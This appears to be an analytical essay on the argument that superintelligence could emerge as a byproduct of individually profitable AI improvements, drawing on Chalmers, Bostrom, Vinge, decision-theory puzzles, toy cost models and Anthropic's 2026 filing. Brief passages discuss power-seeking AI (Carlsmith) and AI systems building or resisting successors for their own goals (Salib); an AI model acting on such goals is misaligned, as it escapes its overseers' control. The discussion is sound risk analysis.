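# Superintelligence as a byproduct of building more useful AI

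## The objection that people will not want superintelligence, and the reply

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans at most cognitive work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Much of the debate since then has been about whether superintelligence is possible and how soon it might arrive. Some people expect that even if it is possible, it will never exist because nobody will want to build it.

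The objection is that people want help with their work, better medicine, and software that does what they ask. They do not want a machine that outclasses them at everything, and the thought of one tends to alarm them. On this view, engineers would have no good reason to build a superintelligence even if they could, and development will level off around the point where AI is as useful as people want it to be.

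One reply, known as the byproduct argument, is that even if nobody wants superintelligence, a series of steps, each profitable on its own, will lead to it. A company improves its assistant because customers pay more for a better one. It builds agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many actions with little supervision) because customers pay even more for work they don't have to oversee. It uses AI to speed up its own research because researchers are expensive and rivals are close behind.

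What the reply has to show depends on what exactly the objection would block. The philosopher David Chalmers worked that out with some care.

### Where the objection sits in Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast Good's idea as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the reasoning fails. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI", in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (The mouse makes this a demanding standard. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asks only for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.) The argument then goes:

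1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers picked these ranges to be conservative; he himself thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100.

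He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. He supports the second by arguing that a method which reaches human level, such as machine learning, will very likely allow further improvement. The third premise is Good's reasoning written as an induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough generations will produce AI++.

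Each generation in that induction must be able to design a significantly better system, and must actually do so. The ability might run out, for instance through diminishing returns. Chalmers discusses that possibility separately, under structural obstacles and correlation obstacles (where skill at designing AI fails to bring other skills with it). The qualifier "absent defeaters" covers the second condition, that systems use the ability they have. He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacities to create intelligent systems.

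Chalmers anticipated the objection that his clause about defeaters makes the conclusion nearly trivial. He writes in his paper that a defeater is not just anything that would prevent a singularity. If human intelligence turned out to be close to the maximum possible, for example, he would count the argument as wrong, not as defeated. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument and wrote about it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took the clause to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, the conclusion amounts to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

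In a footnote, he divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. He reasons that someone with the capacity to do a thing will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable, so if they don't, either the motivation or the circumstances must have been lacking. *Situational* defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war, an accident with some other technology, or a shortage of energy or money. *Motivational* defeaters are either disinclination, where those who could build more intelligent systems don't care to, or active prevention, where some people use legal, financial or military means to stop others from building them.

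The objection that people will not want superintelligence is a claim about disinclination. Chalmers thinks motivational obstacles like this are the most likely defeaters, more likely than disasters or shortages, and he calls it entirely possible that people will actively try to prevent AI or AI+. But he also thinks it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters, and he concludes that the singularity hypothesis deserves to be taken very seriously.

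Chalmers's critics mostly raised other objections. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium of 26 commentaries on his paper, which Awret (2012) surveyed in *Introduction*. Several commentators denied that the brain is the sort of machine anyone could emulate, or that designers of AI could keep improving it. Awret notes that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan entertains motivational defeaters, whereas Pamela McCorduck and Drew McDermott thought structural ones more likely. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers largely kept his 2010 position on motivation. He retained motivational defeaters as a category, describing them as disinterest or a decision not to create successors, and was content with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters.

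Disinclination alone would prevent AI+ only if it were nearly universal among those with the means to build it. Chalmers writes that *most* humans may turn out to be disinclined, but a few well-funded people who want AI+ could still build it. Stopping them would require active prevention by the majority, which takes organisation and enforcement as well as distaste.

Chalmers describes people who do not want to create AI or AI+, the next system at each stage, whereas the everyday objection is about people who do not want superintelligence, the final stage. A person can easily dread superintelligence and still want next year's model.

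### The answer Chalmers offers to proponents

Chalmers offers those who expect a singularity a reply to motivational defeaters that does not rely on demand for more useful AI. They might say that a single AI+ would be enough if it greatly valued creating still greater AI+. It would build a successor with the same values, the successor would do the same, and human reluctance would no longer matter.

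He partly accepts this, and thinks the conclusion may well be correct if such a system were the first AI+. If it came later, other AI+ systems might already be able to control it and block the path to AI++. AI+ systems also might not want successors, either because people designed them that way or because they are intelligent enough to see that successors would not serve their interests. The outcome then depends on the motives and capacities of machines that do not exist yet, which he says are hard to predict.

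The doubt is still plausible. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe a more developed version from the legal scholar Peter Salib. Salib argues that an AI system considering self-improvement may be unable to control the goals of the improved version, and so has a reason to see self-improvement as a threat to its current goals.

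The answer also assumes that an AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human, already exists. It therefore doesn't address the ordinary objection, which is that people may not want to build an AI+. Someone still has to build the first one, and for the answer to work as intended, that machine has to care about making more.

### The byproduct argument

According to the byproduct argument, ordinary human motives can lead to superintelligence even if nobody wants it. The path there is a series of steps, each an increase in what AI systems can do, or in how much they do unsupervised, that someone decides to fund, train or deploy. If each step rewards whoever decides on it, people have a reason to take it whether or not they want the end result.

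The argument does not assume that machines have exotic values, and it applies before any AI+ exists. It is strongest for the progress leading up to AI+, which the single-AI+ answer does not cover. It probably weakens after AI+. It holds as long as people commission and pay for each new system, but if AI systems came to make those decisions themselves, human demand for better products would no longer guarantee that the next system gets built, and Salib's worry would apply again.

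The idea is older than Chalmers's paper. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who brought the word "singularity" into this debate, came near it in a talk for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that the competitive advantage of "every advance in automation", whether in business, in war or even in art, is so great that laws or customs against such things merely ensure that somebody else gets them first. The part that anticipates the byproduct argument is "every advance". Vinge locates the incentive in each improvement taken singly, and says nothing about a desire for the final product. His conclusion, though, is about the futility of bans, which is a claim about active prevention and a good deal stronger than anything needed to answer disinclination. (Chalmers heard much the same reasoning from cadets and staff at West Point. Their consensus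 was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power would then be likelier to get it first.)

Bostrom's 1998 paper gives a nearly complete version of the reply. He answers "pretty confidently" that people will choose to develop superintelligence if it becomes feasible. He argues that every step towards it brings large economic payoffs. People want better drugs, relief from boring or dangerous jobs, and entertainment. The computer industry will invest in the next generation of hardware and software as long as there is competition and profit, and he says armed forces have their own reasons to pursue the technology. He also sees no natural point at which an opponent could plausibly say that AI should go no further.

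Bostrom is less sure about development beyond human equivalence than that summary suggests. He expects the driving forces to overpower any resistance easily up to that point, but allows that strong political forces might then oppose further development because superintelligence could look like a threat to human supremacy or survival. He thinks development might well continue anyway, and the forces he lists that could drive it include short-term profit, curiosity, ideology, and desire for the capabilities that superintelligences might bring to their creators. Profit and curiosity fit the byproduct argument, but desire for those capabilities amounts to wanting superintelligence. So at the point where resistance is most likely, Bostrom's case no longer rests on byproducts alone, and it is unclear whether it could. Bales and colleagues likewise expect developers who reach human level to face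 strategic and economic incentives to continue, but such incentives could apply whether developers want superintelligence itself or only its byproduct benefits.

### What "byproduct" has to mean

The word is loose enough to cover several quite different situations, and the argument is much better under one reading than under the others.

A byproduct can be unforeseen. Vinge imagined that the arrival of superhuman intelligence might surprise even the researchers involved, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He also thought that progress in linking people with computers was bringing it closer, mostly without the developers recognising this. If superintelligence arrived this way, people's not wanting it would make no difference, because nobody would have been asked. But an argument that relied on ignorance would be fragile, since a prominent enough warning would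 defeat it, and there have been warnings for decades. Nor are all developers unaware of where their work could lead. Bales and colleagues quote both Google DeepMind and OpenAI as aiming at artificial general intelligence.

A byproduct can also be foreseen but not wanted, like the exhaust fumes from driving a car. Vinge describes the most extreme form of this when he says that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". This is a harder case than ignorance, because someone who foresees a bad result has some reason to hold back, and the reward for taking the next step has to outweigh that reason.

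Finally, a few of the people involved may be working toward superintelligence deliberately, and may say so. The claim is then that without their ambition, the ordinary rewards would still lead people to take the same steps, though perhaps more slowly.

The byproduct argument requires only that the work leading to superintelligence does not depend on anyone wanting superintelligence. It does not require everyone to be ignorant or unwilling, so a chief executive who openly hopes for superintelligence does not refute it. But ordinary rewards must be enough to motivate even people who understand what is coming and dislike it, since the objection is about them. This is hard to test because, as long as enthusiasts and profit-seekers fund the same work and are sometimes the same people, nobody can directly observe what the profit-seekers would have done alone.

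For the argument to go through, several links have to hold:

- **The steps have to pay.** Whoever funds, trains or deploys a more capable or more autonomous system must expect enough from that system to justify the decision, without counting on superintelligence later.
- **Separate decisions have to add up.** People who would reject the final outcome if they faced it as a single choice must still have reason to take the step in front of them.
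- **The rewards have to point the right way.** Buyers must keep paying for systems that are more general and better than human experts. If cheap, narrow tools of roughly human quality satisfied them, the series would end well short of superintelligence.
- **The last steps have to be ordinary too.** Handing AI research over to AI systems must make sense as a business decision, or else the argument needs someone who is aiming at superintelligence after all.
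- **Nobody stops the sequence partway.** An answer to disinclination can do without this link, but a prediction that superintelligence will arrive cannot, because people who dislike where the steps are heading may turn from reluctance to active prevention.

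## When separately rewarded steps add up to an outcome no one chose

Even if every step between today's AI and superintelligence would reward whoever took it, people might not take them all. Someone who would enjoy each next drink can still stop after the second because he knows where the tenth would leave him. The byproduct argument therefore depends on both these rewards and something that keeps people from stopping when they foresee the outcome.

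### What has to hold besides the rewards

The inference has the shape of an induction, much like the one Chalmers used for his third premise. If the sequence has reached step k, and reaching step k guarantees that someone takes step k+1, then the sequence runs to its end. A reward for step k+1 does not guarantee that by itself. At every stage, four things have to be true:

1. A next step is available.
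2. It pays someone who is able to take it.
3. That person either ignores the endpoint or bears little of its cost.
4. Nobody stops them.

The first condition requires that further improvements exist and that they be large enough. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, there is always another to make, but together they never add up to more than twice the first. Chalmers therefore required each generation to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount.

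The second condition requires more than that someone would benefit from a step. Hospital patients might gain enormously from a better research system, but they can't train one. A developer who can will do so only if enough of that gain comes back as revenue to cover the cost. The reward must also exist when the developer reaches that step. What customers pay for this year's assistant is weak evidence of what the fifteenth improvement from now will earn.

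No one person or company has to meet these conditions at every step. One company could take the first six steps and go bankrupt, and another could take the seventh.

However, the conditions have to hold at every stage. If there were 20 stages, each with an independent 95% chance of meeting all four conditions, the whole sequence would be completed only about 36% of the time. That figure probably makes the argument look weaker than it is, because a failure has to last to end the sequence, and most would be delays. For example, an investor who says no this year may say yes next year, once the price has fallen.

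The third condition matters most for the objection about disinclination. How hard the condition is to meet depends on whether one person makes all the choices or many people each make one.

### One chooser: the self-torturer

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the man cannot feel any difference between neighbouring ones. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He can then stay there or advance by one setting and collect $10,000. He can never go back down.

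Each advance looks like a good bargain, since he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and the high ones are agonising. If he advances every week, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give all the money back to return to 0. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call circular preferences like these intransitive. Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer in some way, and gave the everyday example of people who like to eat but also care about their appearance.

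This is close to a single-person version of the byproduct argument. Each step pays him, the man understands what he is doing, and he would refuse the endpoint if someone offered it to him all at once. Yet philosophers who discuss the case generally don't conclude that he should go to the top. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decisions spread out over time, reports widespread agreement that a plausible account of rationality will tell him to resist advancing one more setting. Philosophers disagree about how he gets to stop.

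Quinn's answer was that the man should pick an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed a version of this with what he calls a no-regret condition. Suppose the man planned to stop at setting 25 and now feels like going on. He expects that if he drops the plan, he will slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it, so he keeps to the plan. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) describes three approaches to such cases, and asking when a person may rationally revise an earlier intention is only one of them.

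Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think this asks too much. Suppose the man plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead. He has more money, and he can't tell the pain from what he would have felt at 25. It is hard to see what he did wrong. They also argue that a rational person shouldn't predict that dropping one plan will take him to the top, since he knows that the top is unacceptable and can stop anywhere before it.

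Tenenbaum and Raffman's alternative starts from ordinary projects such as writing a book. A writer can always read one more newspaper article before getting back to work and still finish the book, but a writer who does this every time will not finish. They call such projects vague, meaning that no single action completes or ruins them and that success depends on the pattern of actions over time. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and leading a life relatively free of pain. Together they require him to stop at an acceptable setting, but any of the many acceptable settings will do. A series of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

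The byproduct argument doesn't much depend on who is right about plans, because on either account a rational person who controls the dial and feels the pain will stop short of the top. A series of individually attractive steps is therefore not enough to lead such a person to an outcome he finds intolerable. It may be enough for an actual person. People smoke themselves to death, and some choose retirement schemes with withdrawal penalties because they don't trust themselves to save.

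#### Does every step really pay?

Some philosophers deny that the man has a puzzle. If the pain from a thousand steps is worse than $10 million is good, then the pain from each step is on average worse than $10,000 is good, so at least some of the steps must be bad trades. (This assumes that the pains and the payments can each be added up.) Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, explain how a step can be a bad trade even when the man feels no difference. Suppose he describes each setting many times during a trial period. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. That gap is evidence of a difference in pain, which he should take into account.

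The reply from Tenenbaum and Raffman that bears most on AI uses risk in place of pain. In their example, smoking does no cumulative damage, but each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation. The hundredth cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk as the first, so if the first is worth smoking, every later one is too. They argue that under standard rational choice theory, a smoker with stable preferences has only two consistent policies, always smoking or never smoking. They find that implausible, because smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems perfectly sensible.

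The risks from new AI systems could add up in this way. If each system carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, 20 of them would carry about an 18% chance, but the decision about the twentieth would look just like the decision about the first. Someone who had accepted a 1% risk at the start would have no new fact to justify stopping, so they would have to base the decision to stop on the whole series.

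Only someone who knows there is a series has that reason. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets his earlier choices, blames his pain on an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends up in unbearable pain, though each of his choices seems rational given what he knew at the time. He is a pure case of someone who ignores the endpoint, and few AI developers are in his position.

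### Many choosers: Kahn's railway

If different people take different steps, each of them may face only one choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that this matters: a person offered $100,000 for one imperceptible increase in pain, with no further offers to come, may rationally accept it and arguably must, even if he would have been right to refuse the same increase as part of a long series. So if a series is divided among enough people, everyone can act sensibly while the total gets worse.

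The economist Alfred Kahn described something like this in 1966 and called it the tyranny of small decisions. His example, as retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It was the only reliable way to reach the town in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane whenever they could. The line didn't earn enough to keep running, and it closed in May 1959. Commuters were dismayed, because they had wanted the railway to be there, but each of their daily choices was too small to express that. The railway made the one large decision, whether to keep the line at all, based on revenue.

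Kahn's general point is that if a hundred people each choose a small thing x, they may bring about 100x, even though they would have voted against it if asked. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching summary of his essay, attributes this to the size of the choices available. People in a market choose one trip or one purchase at a time, and only a government can offer them the large decision. It adds that governments often fail to do this, through lack of foresight or the influence of special interests.

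No traveller in this story was irrational, and a plan would not have helped any of them. A commuter who resolved to take the train every Tuesday would have had a slower trip each Tuesday, and the line would still have closed. The remedies for the self-torturer work because he can keep himself out of pain by his own restraint, whereas no single traveller in Ithaca could have saved the railway that way.

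### Which of the two is more like AI development

AI development is closer to the case with many choosers, though Kahn's commuters are not an exact match.

Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that the self-torturer's puzzle doesn't require imperceptible steps. Increases in pain that he can just barely notice would also work if the payments were large enough. So the comparison with AI development doesn't fail just because a new model is often plainly better than the last. The self-torturer differs from an AI developer in that he feels all of the pain himself and nobody else can turn the dial.

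Suppose instead that one man holds the dial and collects the money, but the current runs through him and a thousand strangers, each feeling an equal small part of the total pain. He now has a much simpler reason to keep turning. Even without circular preferences, he can foresee where the series ends and find that it suits him. The strangers' part of the harm is an external cost, which is the share of a step's expected harm borne by people other than the one who decides to take it. A developer who earns the revenue from a more capable system, while most of any resulting disaster would fall on the public, is in a similar position.

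Customers of AI developers are in much the same position as the commuters in Kahn's story. Someone who pays for a better assistant to help with her work has no practical way to buy this year's improvement without also funding the research that comes after it, and if she cancels her subscription, the research goes ahead without her. The developer is more like the railway, because it makes a few very large decisions, such as whether to train the next model, and bases them partly on revenue. Revenue is a fair measure of how much customers want better assistants, but it doesn't show what they think of superintelligence, just as ticket sales didn't show how much people in Ithaca wanted the railway to exist.

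The resemblance is weaker in the number of participants. Each of the many commuters made almost no difference, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so one company's refusal might matter, depending on what the others would do.

The incentive that matters in training a model belongs to whoever is in a position to train it, but some writing on AI attributes it to humanity as a whole. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that people will probably create highly capable AI agents because such agents are useful, and that "humanity's incentive to create them" grows with the number of tasks people can delegate. (His formal models instead cover how a superintelligence would treat people once it existed.) But humanity does not make this decision collectively. If it did, it would have to weigh the delegated tasks against everything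 that might go wrong, and it might well decline. Thompson comes nearer to the relevant incentive when he writes that governments such as those of the United States and China have strong reasons to race each other.

The self-torturer remains relevant to one case, in which all the developers merge or a single government takes control of the whole field. There would be no more rivals, and a government would have to care about harm to its own public. But Andreou (2005), in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argues that even a unified collective with no internal conflict can ruin itself by following its own understandable preferences when the effect of each step is negligible. The same argument would apply to a central authority approving one modest AI upgrade after another. Such an authority could at least do what Quinn, Bratman or Tenenbaum and Raffman recommend, because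 it could end the process by stopping itself.

### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate the effect of external cost. They are invented and are not estimates of anything about AI.

Suppose one developer can take 20 steps in order. Each step brings a benefit of 10 units, all of which goes to the developer. Step k also brings an expected social loss of 4k units, which is 4 units for the first step, 8 for the second, and 80 for the twentieth. Expected loss is probability times size, so an expected loss of 80 could be an 8% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000. The developer bears 5% of each loss.

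Someone who received the 10 units and bore the entire loss would stop after two steps, because the third would bring a gain of 10 and a loss of 12. The developer's share of that loss is only 0.6 units, and its share of the loss from the twentieth step is still only 4, so it takes all 20 steps. Together they produce a gain of 200 and a loss of 840. The developer bears 42 units of the loss and comes out 158 ahead, while everyone else is worse off by a total of 798.

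The developer in this example is not confused or short-sighted. It could know the full schedule of losses from the first day. If it planned a stopping point, as the self-torturer should, the best one for it would be step 20.

Bearing a larger share of the loss would change the developer's behaviour, but slowly. It would decline step 20 only if its share exceeded 12.5%, since 12.5% of the loss of 80 equals its gain of 10. For it to decline step 3 and so stop at the social optimum, its share would have to exceed 83%. Caring about other people's losses has the same effect as being liable for them. A developer who weighted all the losses at three-quarters of their full value would be giving strangers more consideration than most people do, and would still take step 3.

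It's unclear what share is realistic. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its share of a very large loss shrinks as the loss grows. But the people who run it would be caught in a real catastrophe along with everyone else, and the loss of their own lives, though a tiny fraction of the total, could still outweigh everything they stood to earn. The outcome in the example depends on how the developer's own loss compares with its own gain, and the 5% share is just one way to set that comparison.

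#### Adding the users

The example so far has left out the benefit to users, who buy AI products because they get more out of them than they pay. Suppose each step also brings users 20 units, making the total benefit 30. The best stopping point for society moves to step 7, which brings a benefit of 30 and a loss of 28, while step 8 would bring a loss of 32. The developer still gets 10 units of revenue per step and bears 5% of the loss, so it still takes all 20 steps. The total gain is now 600, against the same loss of 840.

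The table gives the result for various shares. The last two columns show everyone's combined benefit minus their combined loss, first when each step brings 10 units and then when it brings 30.

| Developer's share of the loss | Last step it takes | Net result at 10 a step | Net result at 30 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | −640 | −240 |
| 15% | 16 | −384 | −64 |
| 20% | 12 | −192 | 48 |
| 35% | 7 | −42 | 98 |
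| 100% | 2 | 8 | 48 |

Once the benefit to users is counted, making the developer bear the full loss is no longer ideal. The developer would bear all of the harm but collect only a third of the benefit, so it would stop after step 2 and give up five more steps that are worth taking. It stops in the right place when it also bears about a third of the loss. The example therefore supports stopping at some point, though not as early as possible, and the developer has no reason of its own to stop.

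The users won't stop it either. Suppose a million users divide the 20 units equally and together bear half the loss. At step 20, each gains 20 millionths of a unit by using the new system and loses 40 millionths because the system exists. They would all be better off if nobody had built it. But a user who refuses to buy it gives up the gain and still bears the loss, so she buys it. Her purchases help build a system she would rather not have, much as Kahn's commuters, by not riding the railway, helped close a service they wanted to keep.

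The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that losses rise steadily with each step. Thompson cites a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster technological development weakly reduces existential risk, because it can bring safety improvements sooner. If some of the 20 steps made later ones safer, it would be best to stop later, and if the effect were large enough, there would be no reason to stop at all.

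### Adding a rival

Now suppose a rival takes any step the developer declines. The benefit is again the original 10 a step, and the developer suffers the loss from each step no matter who takes it, as it would in a general catastrophe.

Before, the developer neither gained nor lost anything by declining step 20. Now the rival takes the step if the developer declines. With a 5% share of the loss, the developer ends up with 6 if it takes the step (10 minus 4) and −4 if it declines. With a 50% share, it ends up with −30 if it takes the step and −40 if it declines. Whatever its share, the developer is 10 units better off taking the step, so the 12.5% threshold disappears and even a developer that bore the entire loss would go on to step 20.

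Society's best stopping point and the losses stay the same, but the value of one developer's restraint drops to zero. If a rival needed an extra year for each step, restraint would have some value because it would delay the next step.

If the developer's share of the loss were instead a legal liability owed only by whoever took the step, the developer could avoid it by declining. A developer liable for 15% would stop after step 16, as in the table, but a rival without that liability would take the last four steps. Penalizing only one company in this situation therefore mostly affects which company takes the step. If both companies faced the same liability, both would stop after step 16.

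#### How much work the rivalry does

It is a strong assumption that a rival would take *any* step the developer declines. A rival might do so because it would bear less of the loss, thinks the danger is smaller, or is a government that cares more about power than profit. But a rival in exactly the developer's position might well decline too.

Take two identical developers at step 20, and suppose that if both go ahead they split the 10 units. The loss again reaches both of them no matter who acts. What happens depends on the share of the loss that each one bears:

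- **Below 6.25%**, each gains at least as much from both going ahead as it loses, so neither wants an agreement to stop. The original 5% falls here.
- **Between 6.25% and 12.5%**, both would be better off if neither went ahead, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Above 12.5%**, neither wants to take the step if the other holds back, but each would take it if it expected the other to.

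External cost and rivalry are therefore separate explanations for why developers complete a harmful sequence, though people often conflate them. In the original example, external cost alone is enough to take the developer to step 20. A second developer with the same 5% share would also want to continue, so it would be false for the two to claim that competition was forcing them to. Rivalry matters when developers have enough at stake to want everyone to stop, including themselves.

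Vinge claims that competitors will seize any advance someone else forgoes, and Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point. Both arguments are about rivalry, and how much they explain depends on whether the competitors would prefer a general halt if they could have one. An agreement to halt needs penalties if each competitor would still cheat, but if each would hold back as long as the others did, it needs only a reliable way for them to see that the others are holding back.

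## What buyers pay for: better assistants and more autonomous agents

The worked example assumed that every step earns the developer 10 units. In practice that money has to come from customers, or from investors who expect customers later, and customers may not pay for every kind of progress. The byproduct argument begins with two products, better assistants and agents that need less supervision. Companies have sold both for long enough to check whether the rewards are real.

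### Why buyers would want less supervision

Suppose a task takes an employee two hours by hand, and an AI system can do it in 50 actions. If she spends two minutes checking each action, the task takes her 100 minutes, so the system saves her only 20. If she lets the system finish on its own and spends 15 minutes checking the result, she saves 105 minutes, provided the work is right. If it is wrong, assume she throws it away and does the task herself.

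How much time she saves on average then depends on how reliable each action is. The table uses these invented numbers. Its last column includes a further 200 minutes lost for every failure, for example when an agent deletes files that someone has to restore.

| Chance that each action is right | Chance that all 50 are right | Average minutes saved | Average minutes saved when failures do damage |
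|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 22% | 11 | −145 |
| 99% | 61% | 58 | −21 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99 | 89 |

At 97%, she is better off checking every action. At 99%, she saves nearly three times as much by leaving the system alone, if its failures are harmless. Someone who checks everything anyway would hardly notice the difference between 97% and 99%, but for someone who wants to delegate, it determines whether the product is worth having. If failures do damage, she needs closer to 99.9% before she can stop checking.

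Supervising a system includes telling it what to do as well as checking its work. Thompson points out that specifying the right response to every possible situation would be prohibitively expensive. He compares the buyer to a lawyer with a noisy car, who finds it cheaper to tell a mechanic to fix the noise than to investigate the problem and dictate the repair. He therefore claims that the incentive to build capable agents grows with the number of tasks people can delegate.

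*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, makes the fullest case that buyers will prefer agents. It responds to a proposal for getting the benefits of a very intelligent system safely by building a "tool AI", which would only supply information or predictions while people approved and carried out every action. Branwen thought such tools would lose to agents, which can act better because they don't have to wait for a person. He also expected agents to think better, because they can choose which data to look at, how long to keep computing, and when to use outside software or a database. If he was right about that, even a customer who only wants answers will get better ones from an agent. For example, a coding assistant that can run its own program and read the error messages should produce fewer broken programs than one that can't.

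Branwen's first argument is strong where speed or volume matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker in the situation the table's last column describes, where a person's approval is part of what the buyer pays for. His second argument mostly holds there, since an agent can do all its investigating alone and still ask permission before it does anything irreversible.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a broader account of the incentives in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He was interested in systems with two properties beyond high capability. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, which he calls agentic planning, and they understand reasonably well what gaining or losing power in the real world would let them do, which he calls strategic awareness. He gave three reasons to expect people to build them:

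- **Usefulness.** Many of the tasks people want done involve planning, and a planner does better if it understands the world it is acting in.
- **Available techniques.** The cheapest way to get a system that does some job may be to train a general, agentic one and adapt it, even if a more limited design would have been possible in principle.
- **Byproducts of sophistication.** Training a system to do well at complicated tasks may produce planning and strategic awareness without anyone designing them in.

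Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, assuming it becomes possible and affordable to build them. His first reason is demand. The other two apply even if buyers have no interest in autonomy, because a developer trying only to meet demand for capability could end up with an agent anyway. (He uses "byproduct" for something that training produces, whereas the byproduct argument uses it for something that commerce produces.) Sales figures can provide some evidence about usefulness, but they can't confirm these two reasons, which depend on facts about training methods that could change.

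### What the accounts show

For years, the public evidence on AI revenue consisted mainly of run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent month or so to a full year. Companies choose when to announce them, and nobody audits them. Better figures became available when Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable models of its time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, made its accounts public, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter.

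The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. US rules require an outside auditor to examine annual accounts in such a filing. The quarterly figures come from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, who notes that the interim statements are unaudited. (The first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second quarter.)

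| Period | Revenue, $ million | Operating profit or loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | −551 |
| 2024 | 386 | −2,980 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | −8,060 |
| 2026, first quarter | 4,731 | −1,667 |
| 2026, second quarter | 11,555 | 974 |
| 2026, third quarter | 16,956 | −567 |

Much of the growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. These customers mostly pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that they spent about $3.8 billion this way in 2025, compared with $789 million in subscriptions.

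Existing customers have also increased their spending. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even after counting those who cut back or left. The measure excludes individual subscribers on fixed-price plans. Such a large increase would be unlikely if businesses tried AI, got the modest help they wanted and stopped there.

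Charging by the token also gives sellers a reason to want more autonomous agents. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interviewee named Rolfes describes customers who deploy more agents to complete more steps, so that each task consumes more tokens and brings Anthropic more revenue. An agent that works through a code base for an hour can use far more tokens than the few hundred an assistant uses to answer one question.

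The share of revenue that comes from agents is harder to estimate. The best figure is for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had a revenue run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That would be a bit less than a fifth of the company's total run rate at the time, about $14 billion. The figure is unaudited. It also excludes agents that customers build on Claude, so the true share is probably higher.

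### Whether buyers pay for capability itself

Revenue could grow this quickly because more people discovered a product that was already good enough. The byproduct argument holds only if customers reward improvement, because otherwise a developer could stop training new models and keep selling the old ones.

Models that Anthropic released in the six months to September 30, 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an article in the corporate finance newsletter OnlyCFO. Customers evidently don't stay with old models for long. Some may have switched for reasons other than wanting a better model, though, such as a lower price or software that selects the latest version automatically. New models are often cheaper to use. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, although it was released in September,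 too late to explain much of the quarter's revenue.

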